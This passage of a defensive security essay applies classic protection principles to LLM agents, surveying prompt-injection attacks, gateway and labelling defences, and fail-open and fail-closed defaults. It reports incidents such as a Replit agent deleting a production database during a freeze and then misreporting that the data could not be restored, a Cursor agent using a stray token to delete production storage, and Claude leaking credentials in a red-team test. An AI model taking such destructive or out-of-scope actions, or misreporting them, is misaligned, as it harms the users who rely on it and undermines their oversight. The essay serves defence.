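Rights can also pass from a subagent to the main agent. If a user grants a background subagent's request for the rest of the session, the permission applies to the main agent too, even if the user meant to approve it only for a narrow search task.

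Removing a tool from a subagent doesn't necessarily remove the ability it provides. The code reviewer in Anthropic's example has no editing tools but can still change files through the shell. A subagent with its own copy of the project may also run commands outside that copy. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* reports that before version 2.1.203, an isolated subagent's commands could run in the main copy, for example if its own copy disappeared while it was working. Version 2.1.203 made such commands fail, but the check covered only the folder where the user had started Claude Code. Version 2.1.210 extended it to the rest of the project.

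A precaution against malicious projects creates a further gap. A subagent's definition can include its own hook, such as one that permits only read-only database queries. If the definition is in a project folder the user hasn't trusted, Claude Code skips the hook but still runs the subagent, and reports the omission only in a debugging log. Unattended sessions don't count as trusted here, even though they automatically trust hooks in settings files. A company that relies on such a hook should therefore put it in its organisation-wide settings, where it also covers subagents.

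### Trusting a subagent's report

A subagent can make an agent safer by serving as a quarantined model, as in CaMeL and FIDES. It could read a suspicious ticket and return only the product name and the type of fault. Anthropic recognises this benefit but warns that a subagent makes the system less safe if the main agent trusts the subagent's report more than raw tool output because it came from its own subagent.

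For example, the subagent might read a ticket that falsely says a supervisor has approved the release of a customer's record. If it reports "release approved by supervisor", the main agent receives the claim as a statement from its own subagent, with no sign that it came from a ticket. A careless summary is enough to cause this, even if the subagent followed no instructions in the ticket. Under the labelling rule that Costa and colleagues use, the report would stay untrusted because its information came from an untrusted ticket.

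Claude Code labels each subagent's report with a header stating that instructions and claims of approval inside it carry no authority from the user. It also scans the report, marking text that imitates its system messages and flagging mentions of settings that weaken permissions. Anthropic says the scan doesn't judge whether a report is malicious, and it wouldn't catch the supervisor's false approval. The main agent's next tool call still goes through the usual permission checks, which matter more. In auto mode, a model-based check also reviews the subagent's work and report before the main agent receives them.

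A subagent can also misplace its trust in the main agent. Most subagents start without the user's conversation and receive only a task written by the main agent, which they treat as normal direction. If a planted instruction has already misled the main agent, the subagent may receive it as an ordinary assignment, with no sign that it came from a ticket. A gateway that judges the subagent's calls against that assignment would have the same problem. It needs a source other than the agents' messages to each other for the user's original request and the origin of the data.

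## Least privilege: credentials, tools and data

Limiting a subagent to its parent's rights protects little if the parent can do almost anything. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) observes that coding agents routinely inherit their user's files, credentials and network access, and then read text from strangers. The owner has to remove whatever access the agent doesn't need, whereas Saltzer and Schroeder wanted owners to start with no access and grant only what the job requires.

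### What an agent's privileges consist of

An agent's privileges depend on which tools it may call, with which arguments, under whose credentials, on which data and for how long. Restricting only some of these may achieve little. For example, a support agent whose only tool is a database query can still delete every customer's record if the tool accepts any query and runs it under an administrator's account.

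Common authorisation systems often restrict an action's arguments too coarsely. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a program act for a user on another service. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues consider a user whose task requires sending $100 to Bob. OAuth would grant the agent the right to make transfers in general, although the task needs only this one. If a planted instruction then leads the agent to pay someone else, the bank receives a properly authorised request.

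Rights over data can be finer than "read" and "write". Anthropic lets Cowork open a folder for reading only, for reading and writing, or for reading and writing without deletion. An agent that edits reports rarely needs to delete them, though it can still ruin a file by overwriting it.

Time limits on access matter because an agent's needs change during a task. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that needs a file for one step. An ordinary allowlist keeps the file available for the whole run, so if the agent later reads a planted instruction, it can still act on that file. The paper's reference monitor, PORTICO, grants access when the step begins and revokes it when the step ends.

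### A credential for one ticket

Suppose the company with the support agent has 50,000 customers, and the agent uses one database account that can read and change all their records. The company could instead give the agent a separate credential for each ticket.

| | Old credential | Ticket credential |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Read, change and delete | Read |
| Records | All 50,000 customers | The customer who opened the ticket |
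| Fields | All, including staff notes about fraud | Contact details and orders |
| Lifetime | Until someone revokes it | Until the ticket closes |
| Where it is | The agent's settings file | The gateway |

When a customer signs in and opens a ticket, the ticketing system records the customer's number. A separate service creates a credential for that customer and ticket. The gateway attaches the credential to the agent's queries, so the agent never handles it. However, this makes the gateway a more attractive target. The database enforces the credential's limits and returns nothing for other customers. When staff close the ticket, the service revokes the credential.

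The customer's number has to come from the sign-in, because a sender could put anyone's number in the text of a ticket.

The model is as likely as before to follow an instruction planted in a ticket, but it can now leak only one record, and it can't change or delete that record. The rule that checks an email's recipient is still necessary because the agent could send the record to the wrong person.

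The credential also doesn't limit how much the agent can collect over many tickets. If the agent handles 300 tickets a day, an attacker who controls its program could gather up to 300 records a day through individually permitted queries. Surapani and colleagues identify the lack of limits on aggregation as one of the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorisation.

Under the new arrangement, the agent will be unable to resolve some legitimate tickets. For example, a customer may ask about a charge that turns out to be on a relative's account, and the agent will have to pass the ticket to a person. The company also has to delete every copy of the old credential that the agent can read, or the agent may find one and use it.

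### Why the minimum is hard to find

The ticket credential is fairly easy to design because every ticket needs roughly the same access. Access for a general assistant is harder to design because its job isn't known in advance and can change as it works. Reviewers also have no fixed code to inspect to see why the assistant needs each permission because, according to Christodorescu and colleagues, an agent effectively creates many programs as it goes.

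Users also rarely say what an agent must leave alone. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user casually asks for a folder to be tidied. The folder contains two project files, two junk files and a backup of credentials. Three of four coding agents deleted the backup, although no attacker had misled them. The agents needed permission to delete files for this task, but only for the two junk files.

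Stating an agent's limits seems to help a lot. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), three products repeated 128 tasks with explicit rules about what they were authorised to do, and proposed no out-of-scope action in 384 runs. This suggests that missing instructions cause many out-of-scope actions, but a company still has to get those instructions from users who don't normally write them.

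*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that even a completely described task can have several minimal sets of rights, with no standard rule for choosing among them. Suppose a customer asks when a parcel will arrive. The support agent could read the company's delivery record, which also contains the customer's home address, or send the order number to the courier's tracking service. Each option avoids a right that the other needs. The choice depends on whether the company is more worried about the agent having the address or the courier receiving the query. The paper recommends showing such alternatives to whoever approves the access.

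For recurring tasks, a company can look for unnecessary permissions by experiment. *Aletheia* (2026) runs a coding agent with all its requested permissions, then repeats the task from the same starting point with one permission removed. If the result passes the same functional tests, the permission was probably unnecessary. This method needs care when the agent can do a task in more than one way. In the parcel example, the agent can use either the delivery record or the tracking service, so removing one at a time would make both permissions look unnecessary, but removing both would make the task impossible.

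### AgentSandbox and short-lived agents

AgentSandbox, the conceptual design by Zhang and colleagues, limits an agent's information as well as its actions. A persistent agent keeps the user's long-term profile, which may include credit card details, contact information and travel preferences. This agent doesn't deal with outside services itself. For each task, the system creates a short-lived agent, which starts with no personal information and ends with the task.

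Suppose the user asks for a five-day trip to Paris:

1. The persistent agent gathers relevant context from the user's profile.
2. A data minimiser decides which parts the task needs, such as dates and preferences, and passes only those to a short-lived agent.
3. The short-lived agent contacts flight and hotel services through a firewall, which checks the messages in both directions against a required format and fixed rules.
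4. A response filter checks the short-lived agent's results before the persistent agent receives them.

If a compromised hotel service asks for the user's social security number, the short-lived agent can't reveal the number because it never received it. If a flight service returns an instruction to pay $500 to a stranger, the firewall should reject the instruction because it doesn't fit the expected format. An instruction that gets past the firewall can influence only the current short-lived agent, unless the response filter also misses it.

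In AgentSandbox, the data minimiser makes the main least-privilege decision. The system adjusts its data-sharing policy by rewarding both task success and privacy, and stores what it learns as prompts for a model; only the firewall stays fixed. Users therefore don't have to write detailed rules, but the minimiser can still misjudge what a task needs. If it finds a disclosure unjustified, the agent may ask the user for a reason before releasing the data.

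Zhang and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in banking, Slack messaging, travel and office work, with planted instructions in the tools' results. The table shows their figures averaged across the four areas.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.35% | 83.81% | 58.84% |
| Tool filter | 8.90% | 71.24% | 60.10% |
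| AgentSandbox | 4.34% | 82.00% | 65.04% |

The text of the AgentSandbox paper gives 58.84% as the rate of successful attacks on the undefended agent, but the paper's detailed results show that this is the rate of tasks completed under attack. The correct attack success rate is 44.35%, which makes AgentSandbox's improvement smaller, though still large.

The tool filter is a simpler form of least privilege. Before the agent starts, a model chooses the tools that the task needs, and the system removes the rest. This blocked most attacks but reduced ordinary usefulness by about 13 percentage points, compared with less than two for AgentSandbox. Removing a whole tool is a crude restriction when only some uses of it are dangerous.

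The main test ran GPT-4o, a 2024 model, against one style of attack, in which a message tells the agent to do something else before the user's task. It doesn't show how well the data minimiser would work against an attacker who knows how it works. The comparison also tested all the components together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from giving the agent less data.

### Progent and rules for each call

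*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a check between the agent and its tools, but doesn't restrict what the agent knows. A policy consists of rules that allow or forbid a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. "Forbid" rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. For example, a policy might let an agent send Slack messages only to Alice.

A model writes the initial policy from the user's request and the list of available tools, before the agent has read any outside text. The policy may need to change later. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a particular email from Alice, and the initial policy allows the agent only to find that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs three more tools. Once the agent has looked up the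 account name, a new policy can restrict Slack messages to that recipient.

One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to comply, but Progent blocks the call because no rule allows sending email. Progent returns an explanation, and the agent then posts the summary.

A planted instruction could also fool the model that updates the policy, so Progent doesn't let that model add rights on its own. Progent accepts a change automatically only if the old policy already allowed every call that the proposed one allows. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval.

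Progent tests this by turning both policies into logical formulas and giving them to a solver, a program that can determine whether one formula implies another. The solver checks for any call that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. If the update changes the permitted recipient from Alice to Eve, the number of permitted recipients stays the same, but the solver finds a newly permitted call, so Progent treats the change as an expansion.

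Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, which means that the set of permitted calls can only shrink unless someone approves an expansion. The design greatly reduced successful attacks in their tests, but it doesn't guarantee that the initial policy was right. If that policy was too broad, every later one can be too. A company can also configure Progent to approve all expansions automatically, which lets the set of permitted calls grow without anyone reviewing it.

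Some attacks need no additional rights. A shopping agent must be able to choose among products, so an attacker may persuade it to prefer one without causing a forbidden call. Shi and colleagues put such attacks outside Progent's scope, along with attacks that affect only the agent's written answers.

### Prompt Flow Integrity and two sets of credentials

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* assigns rights according to whether an agent reads trusted data. A trusted agent receives the user's request and has a privileged token that gives it access to all the user's tools and data. An untrusted agent processes material such as web pages, and its token has few rights. By default it has none, so the agent can only work on the data it receives.

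As in FIDES, the trusted agent refers to untrusted text only by name. If the user asks it to find an event and email the details to a friend, the untrusted agent reads the event's web page and extracts the date and location. The trusted agent then emails these details without reading them.

The event page could still contain false details or a malicious link, so the system alerts the user whenever untrusted data is about to enter an operation that the untrusted agent couldn't perform itself. It gives a separate alert before the trusted agent follows untrusted text as instructions, for example when installing software from a web page. Each alert shows the data, its source and its intended use.

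In tests with four models from 2024, attackers affected between 39% and 81% of AgentDojo tasks when the agent had no defence, and none when it used the new design. However, the researchers counted an attack as unsuccessful whenever the system raised an alert, because the user might refuse. A user who approves every alert would get a much worse result. The design averaged 1.49 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 for a system that asked before every tool call.

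The extra work increased the time per task by 63% and the amount of text processed by 91%. For a set of shell tasks, both more than tripled. The researchers wrote the policies for trusted data and token rights by hand.

The support agent would raise many alerts under the default settings, because its replies depend on tickets from strangers. The trusted agent keeps all the user's rights, including those the task doesn't need. Separating the credentials therefore limits the damage an attacker's text can do, but does much less about destructive mistakes an agent makes on its own. The two agents should have different tokens, and the trusted agent's token should also be limited to the task.

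### Turning a request into a policy

All these designs need a person or model to decide what the task requires, and models don't yet do this reliably. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* introduced AuthBench, a test of 120 terminal tasks. For each task, a model writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct permissions, and programs checked whether the task and various attacks would succeed under the model's policy. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), frontier models sometimes withheld access that a task needed while granting access that it didn't.

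The same paper cites another test, FORTIS, which found substantial over-privilege among ten frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites research in which models also tended to give subagents too much access to a workspace when delegating.

A rule checker can enforce a policy exactly, but if a model writes the policy, the system is only as dependable as that model. If the model grants too much access on 2% of tasks, a company with 1,000 tasks a day has about 20 faulty policies a day, and the checker enforces them as written. Surapani and colleagues describe a circularity when a model writes the policy that governs it, because a single misunderstanding can produce both a wrong action and a rule that permits it.

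*FAVA* (2026) states this limit explicitly. Its formal guarantee begins only after a model has translated the request into a structured list of intentions, protected assets, and allowed and forbidden actions. Ordinary software then turns the list into a graph, and a solver checks proposed actions against that graph.

Model-written policies can still be useful, because a model that writes a policy before reading outside data is less exposed to attackers than one that judges every tool result. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) reports encouraging results for one such system, PAuth, in which a model turns the user's request into code and fixed software derives exact rules from that code. PAuth blocked all 634 calls outside the users' tasks. Two of the researchers inspected the rules for 100 tasks and found that they matched what the tasks required.

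They argue that a coding error will usually block a legitimate call, because it is unlikely to produce a rule that happens to match an attacker's call. This argument is convincing for well-specified requests but less so for ambiguous ones. If a user asks an agent to pay "the usual supplier", the model may choose the wrong company and write a precise rule that allows the payment.

A policy writer is also vulnerable if the request comes from an attacker. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned about this risk in an earlier version of Progent, where a tool's result could lead the model updating the policy to relax the rules. Progent now requires approval to relax them, but it still assumes that the user's initial request is benign. That assumption doesn't hold for the support agent, whose tasks arrive as tickets from strangers. Its company would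 do better to write one template for all tickets, like the credential described above, and let the ticketing system fill in the customer's number.

Progent can also apply an organisation's fixed policies before the policy for a particular task. No task policy can permit a call that the organisation forbids, so the organisation's limits hold even when a model makes the finer decisions.

### Credentials within reach at Anthropic

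Such an upper limit would have helped in an internal security exercise that Anthropic ran in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee what looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt resembled routine setup instructions, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. In 25 attempts with the same prompt, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

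The apparent task needed neither access to the credentials file nor permission to send data to an unknown address. Removing either right would have stopped the leak. A model that wrote a policy from the prompt might well have granted both, because the user's instructions included both actions. Anthropic concluded that only limits in the agent's environment would work, including restrictions on files and outgoing connections. All 24 failures involved one prompt, so they don't provide a general success rate for such attacks.

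### Two deletions of production data

Agents have also misused excessive rights when no attacker was involved. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the app's live database even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

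Replit's agent did not need permission to change the production database, which holds an app's live data, during development work. The freeze was an instruction to the model and did not remove this permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion should never have been possible. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, which SaaStr regarded as the most significant of the changes. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can change the development database but can only read production data, through a copy. This prevents a repeat of the deletion, although an agent that can read live customer data may still leak it.

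The second case, in April 2026, involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses and was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database (2026) records that the agent encountered a credential mismatch while working in a staging environment, which is used for testing changes. To fix this, the agent deleted a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, that contained the production database.

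The agent used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to its task. In an account quoted by The Daily WTF, founder Jer Crane says PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane didn't know that the token could also be used to delete production data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage.

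In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane said that the agent had deleted the volume's backups too. But in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups appear unavailable, and that Railway kept separate disaster backups and later recovered all the customer's data.

The agent had at least two rights it didn't need. It could read a production token while working on a test environment, and that token, meant for managing domains, could also delete storage. Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but Abdelwahab acknowledges that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. Even a project token might have been too broad, since managing domains doesn't require permission to delete a database in the same project.

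Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API that the agent used deleted data immediately. Railway has now added the same delay to the API and postponed the deletion of backups. It also recommends connecting agents through its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens limited to the workspaces and projects that the user selects. The server offers a fixed set of tools, but an agent could still misuse one of them, or find an old account token on disk and bypass the server, as the agent at PocketOS did. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

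## Fail-safe defaults: missing rules, failed checks and requests for approval

A narrow token or a precise rule covers only the calls that somebody thought about. Suppose the company gives its support agent a new refund tool and forgets to write a rule for it. Whatever the gateway does when the agent first calls the tool is the default, even if nobody chose it.

### Four situations that need a default

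A gateway can lack a basis for its decision because no rule covers the call, a check is down or too slow, the data has no label, or the gateway can't read its policy. In such a case, it fails open if it allows the call and fails closed if it refuses. The table shows what each choice would mean for the support agent.

| Situation | Result of failing open | Result of failing closed |
|---|---|---|
| No rule covers the refund tool | The agent can issue any refund, and the log shows ordinary permitted calls | Customers wait for refunds until someone writes a rule |
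| The service that scans outgoing emails is down | Emails go out unscanned until the service recovers | The agent can't answer anyone |
| A staff note about fraud has no label | The agent may email the note to the customer | The agent can't use the note in a reply |
| A typing error makes the policy file unreadable | No rule applies to any call | Every call stops, including harmless ones |

A company can reasonably choose differently for each row. An outage usually ends within hours, but a missing rule or label can last for years if the gateway fails open. An unreadable policy affects every call at once, so failing open and failing closed both have serious drawbacks. The gateway can often avoid the choice by using the last policy it could read, but that policy may still contain a permission the administrator was trying to withdraw.

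### Why a mistake should show up as a refusal

Saltzer and Schroeder credited the principle of fail-safe defaults to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They wanted designers to argue for why an object should be accessible rather than why it shouldn't be. Their practical argument was about how people discover mistakes.

Suppose an administrator lists ten partner companies that the support agent may email, and mistypes one address. The gateway refuses messages to that partner, and someone soon complains. If the administrator instead lists ten competitors that the agent must not email, a mistyped address lets messages through to one of them, and nobody has a reason to notice during normal use.

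Reports from users of the coding tool Cursor show both kinds of mistake. Cursor lets users write hooks that can block an agent's actions. In *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, a forum report about a version from May 2026, a user complained that Cursor had begun to block an action when a hook returned an empty answer. Earlier versions had treated an empty answer as permission. The user reported the refusals as a bug because they got in the way.

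The opposite mistake was harder to find. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a user's hook was supposed to deny certain actions but let them through on Windows. Cursor had put an invisible character in front of the data it sent to the hook. The script couldn't read the data, and its error handling returned "allow". When the user tested the script by hand, the character was absent, so the script returned "deny".

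Cursor has a setting that makes it fail closed when a hook fails, but it could not help here because the script had returned a valid answer. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this problem by applying the principle to a mechanism's implementation as well as its outward appearance. A policy may deny everything by default while the code that handles its errors allows everything by default.

People also need to recognise when an action has been refused. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting* lists cases in which an overly strict sandbox produces errors that look like unrelated bugs, such as a network address that seems to be in use already. A developer may spend hours on the wrong problem, or turn off the sandbox because the error goes away without it. A gateway can reduce this risk by returning the reason for each refusal, as Progent does.

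### Denylists and allowlists for commands

Many coding agents run some shell commands without asking for approval. A product can control this with a denylist of commands that need approval or an allowlist of commands that don't. Whoever writes a denylist has to anticipate every harmful command and every way to write it, including inside a script. Until someone updates the list, a newly installed program runs without approval under a denylist but needs approval under an allowlist.

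In version 1.3, released in July 2025, Cursor replaced its denylist for automatic runs with allowlists. Cursor's *Changelog* describes the change as a security improvement, and AlternativeTo's *Cursor 1.3 adds agent terminal sharing, faster edits, and enterprise controls* also reported it that month.

An allowlist gives little protection if its entries are too broad. If it includes a program that runs scripts, for example, the agent can do anything a script can do. When a user turns on Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews actions, Claude Code drops allow rules known to have this effect, such as blanket shell access. Anthropic calls this a best-effort measure. It is in effect a denylist of allow rules, so it can miss a dangerous rule that nobody anticipated.

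Deny rules are still useful alongside an allowlist because they can override an entry that turns out to be too broad. In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks an action before the reviewing model considers it, and the user's stated intent can't override the rule. A user can also set a limit in conversation, such as telling the agent not to publish code before a review. Anthropic warns that such a limit can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. A limit that has to hold for the whole session should therefore be a deny rule.

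A product with an allowlist for commands may have looser defaults elsewhere. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, an agent can by default read files outside the project without approval. On 1 October 2026, Cursor added a mode that requires approval for this. Cursor describes network access from its sandbox as blocked by default, but the default network setting allows dozens of domains that developers commonly need, including code-hosting and cloud storage services. If allowing a domain permits everything the agent can do there, as Anthropic concluded after the Cowork leak, this default is generous. Users can instead limit the sandbox to their own list of domains.

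Sometimes the missing rule is one that would tell the gateway to run a check. Microsoft lets customers of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, attach guardrails to models and agents. An agent's own guardrail fully replaces its model's. If the agent's guardrail has no control for tool calls, Foundry doesn't scan them, even if it scans the user's messages and the agent's final answers for the same kind of content.

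An administrator can also add a check to a guardrail that has no effect on agents. Foundry doesn't yet support some preview checks for agents, so these checks work on models but do nothing on agents. They still appear in the guardrail, and the administrator may assume that they protect both.

### When a check can't finish

Microsoft's filter for hosted OpenAI models fails open. It uses classification models to detect content such as violence and self-harm in prompts and replies. As of April 2026, Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* stated that if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering.

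The reply then carries an error object with the message that the contents are not filtered, but its status code is 200, the standard code for success. A prompt that the filter rejects returns the error code 400. A program that checks only the status code would therefore detect a rejected prompt but treat an unfiltered reply as a normal success.

Microsoft advises developers to check for the error object. A company could have its gateway do this for all its agents and withhold any reply that contains the object. Replies would then fail closed instead of open, which is Microsoft's default. This wouldn't help with the prompt, which the model would already have processed.

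Cursor's hooks similarly fail open by default. A hook signals success or a block with specific exit codes, the numbers that programs return when they finish. Cursor treats any other code as a failed hook and lets the action proceed, so a hook that crashes usually permits the action it was checking. Users can choose to make hooks fail closed instead, so that a failure blocks the action.

Claude Code's sandbox can fail open too. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. A developer at the computer may notice the warning, but on an unattended server there may be nobody to read it. Administrators can turn the failure into a hard stop, a setting Anthropic intends for organisations that require the sandbox.

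Snowflake's *Permission modes* describes an automatic mode for the company's agent, CoCo, in which a model reviews most actions that aren't routine. If the model fails or takes too long, CoCo defaults to the normal approval prompt. This is less convenient for the user, but no action skips review because of the failure, as long as someone is there to answer the prompt.

### When the gateway can't read a policy or an answer

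Even a check that decides correctly can fail to block an action if the gateway can't read its answer. *beforeShellExecution hook*, another report on Cursor's forum, describes a hook that denied commands and copied their text into its explanations. Some commands contained characters that made the answer invalid, and Cursor ran them. The hook had exited with the success code, so Cursor didn't treat it as failed. A Cursor employee agreed that failing open was the wrong default for security hooks.

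Allowing the command by default is a bad choice here, because text in the command itself made the answer unreadable. More generally, a gateway should require a readable "allow" before it acts, instead of looking for a readable "deny". Agentgateway's advice to prefer "allow" or "require" rules follows the same reasoning.

### Missing labels in FIDES

In May 2026, Microsoft released an experimental version of FIDES, the labelling design by Costa and colleagues, in its Agent Framework. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledged that a tool without a label counted as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label a tool that read customers' emails, the system would treat a stranger's text as trustworthy and safe to publish. Microsoft asked developers whether a stricter default made sense.

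Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) also reported in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that a forgotten label defaults to trusted. But by June 2026, Microsoft's documentation said that output from an unlabelled tool counts as untrusted by default. Other unlabelled content still counts as trusted and public, on the assumption that the developer controls it.

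Microsoft describes the new default for tools as failing closed, but this applies only to trust, and the output still counts as public. If the support agent's fraud notes come from an unlabelled tool, the check on untrusted data can stop the notes from influencing a sensitive action, but the confidentiality check alone won't stop the agent from publishing them. A company with private data should also change the confidentiality default.

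The documentation contains another rule for unlabelled tools, which gives their output the combined label of their inputs. Under this rule, the output would be trusted if all the inputs were trusted. A developer who depends on the stricter default should test that it applies.

Microsoft also offers a trial mode that tracks labels and records what the system would have blocked, without blocking anything. This works well for finding rules that are too strict. It is much less useful for finding a secret mislabelled as public, because the system would have allowed that secret through and so records no violation.

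### The case for failing open

Stricter defaults can stop people from working. *Design Decisions*, the notes for an open-source tool that scans coding agents' prompts and replies, calls it unacceptable to block someone's work because of an infrastructure problem. The tool therefore lets everything through if its scanning service is unreachable, its configuration is missing or invalid, or its own code fails.

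Suppose the support agent makes 10,000 calls a day, the check is unavailable for 0.1% of them, and one call in 1,000 is harmful. If the gateway fails open, ten calls a day go unchecked, and a harmful one gets through about once every 100 days. If it fails closed, it refuses ten calls a day, nearly all of them legitimate. Failing open is probably better for a check that only looks for rude language in replies.

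The calculation assumes that outages and attacks are unrelated. An attacker who can overload the check, or who notices when it is down, can make a harmful call while it isn't working. If the gateway fails closed, the same attacker can stop the agent from working, but for a support desk this is usually less harmful than leaking customers' records.

The availability argument is also weaker for an invalid configuration than for an outage. An invalid configuration doesn't correct itself, and nobody has an urgent reason to fix it if the tool keeps letting everything through. The tool could check the configuration when someone installs or changes it, before any work depends on it.

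Failing closed can disable more than the unsafe operation. Claude Cowork originally ran its agent loop inside a virtual machine. When the virtual machine failed to start, no code ran without isolation, but the whole product was unusable. Anthropic later moved the loop outside the virtual machine. Code execution still fails closed, which is better than letting code run unprotected, but Claude can now respond even when the virtual machine fails to start.

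A fail-closed setting can also turn an unrelated bug into an outage. *Agent Shell hard-locks* reports that Cursor sometimes lost track of the component that runs hooks, so a hook timed out before its script started. With the fail-closed setting on, Cursor then refused the agent's shell commands until the user reloaded the window. Cursor fixed the causes it had found and advised the user to keep the setting. Its staff acknowledged that when Cursor itself fails to start a hook, it still responds as if the hook had denied the command. Users would find the problem sooner if Cursor's message distinguished the two cases.

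A gateway's default can instead depend on what the action can do. AegisAgent's *Security Model* describes an open-source gateway that always denies unknown agents and tools. (This gateway is separate from the Aegis system in the earlier tests.) If the gateway is unreachable, the software on the agent's side refuses actions that change something or carry high risk. The gateway also denies high-risk actions when it can't write to its log.

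With a similar arrangement, the support agent could keep looking up delivery dates during an outage but couldn't issue refunds. The software on the agent's side would need its own reliable list of risky actions, since it couldn't check with the gateway. The company would also have to decide whether reading is low-risk, because an agent that reads a customer's record during an outage still has the data when its email access returns.

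### Asking the user

A gateway can ask a person to allow or deny an action instead of deciding itself, but its security then depends on how carefully the person answers. Claude Code first worked this way, and Anthropic thought the approach could work because most users were developers who could read the commands.

Within weeks, Anthropic observed approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows. Users approved about 93% of prompts, so most prompts interrupted them without changing what happened. Such interruptions lead users to expect that the answer will be yes. The approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, because careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. Measuring carelessness would require knowing how often users approved harmful requests.

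The sandbox cut prompts by 84% by changing what needed a decision. A user who had seen 100 prompts a day would then see 16, and could give each one about six times as much attention for the same total effort. The figure doesn't show whether users actually do so.

This fits the 1975 principle of psychological acceptability. A permission prompt is easy to click, but answering it correctly may require working out what a long shell command does. A rule that an agent may change the files in one folder is much easier to understand. The sandbox can still prompt the user about network access, and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that asks the user to confirm newly requested domains. That question is simpler than one about a command, though the Cowork leak went to a domain that most users would have approved.

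Anthropic also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more often while it worked. They seem to watch the overall direction of the work instead of checking each step. This may be a sensible use of their attention, but it works only if they notice problems in time, which gets harder as agents write more complicated commands or work in groups. Interrupting an agent also doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

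Where approving an exception requires knowledge that the typical user lacks, as with Cowork, Anthropic recommends a fixed boundary set by administrators.

Cursor has moved away from constant prompts too. On 22 May 2026, it deprecated its "Ask Every Time" mode, although users can get the same behaviour with an empty allowlist. A week later, it made Auto-review the recommended default. In this mode, a model reviews calls that are neither on the allowlist nor in the sandbox. If a company's settings make that model unavailable, users fall back on the allowlist mode.

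Some tasks seem to need a person's approval whatever the design. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads an email and, if it is a meeting request, adds the meeting to a calendar. The agent can't do this task unless the email, which is untrusted text, influences its action. Systems such as CaMeL may ask the user to approve such an action, but an attacker can then target the user's judgement as well as the model.

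A request for approval can itself fail. According to *Capability Matrix*, a compatibility record by an outside developer, Cursor mishandled hooks that returned "ask" instead of "allow" or "deny". From version 2.4.21 until the end of version 2, Cursor silently treated "ask" as "deny". In version 3, up to at least 3.2.16, it treated "ask" as "allow", so commands meant to need a person's approval ran without a prompt. The outside developer's software now converts "ask" to "deny" for Cursor.

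Users can also approve more than they meant to. In *Run mode not respected*, a user who had chosen the allowlist mode complained about a pre-ticked box on Cursor's approval prompt. Approving a command without unticking the box switched all future work to Auto-review. A Cursor employee agreed that this wasn't clear enough about consent, but pointed out that Auto-review still checks risky commands.

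AegisAgent's design ties each approval to the exact action that the person saw, so an agent can't get approval for a $20 refund and then issue one for $2,000. Each approval works only once and expires if it isn't used in time, after which the gateway denies the action. Any gateway that asks for approval needs a similar rule for unanswered requests, because an agent working overnight may wait hours for a reply.

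## Economy of mechanism: how much has to be trusted

It takes code to tie an approval to one exact action, label data, issue a credential for each ticket and fail closed. All of this code joins the trusted computing base, where a mistake can undo the protection. Economy of mechanism, the principle of keeping the protection small and simple, therefore conflicts with many of the repairs the other three principles call for.

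### What a gateway adds to the trusted part

The support agent's recipient rule, which compares an email's address with the one on the ticket, might take a dozen lines of code, but a gateway that applies the rule needs many more.

| Part | What it does | What a fault there can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Parsers | Turn traffic into tool names and arguments | The gateway approves one request and forwards another |
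| Provider adapters | Translate calls into the format of each model provider or tool | An argument lands in a field that no rule checked |
| Plug-ins | Add checks, such as a scan for personal data | An attacker gains the gateway's own rights |
| Policy store | Holds the rules | An attacker who can write to it can permit anything |
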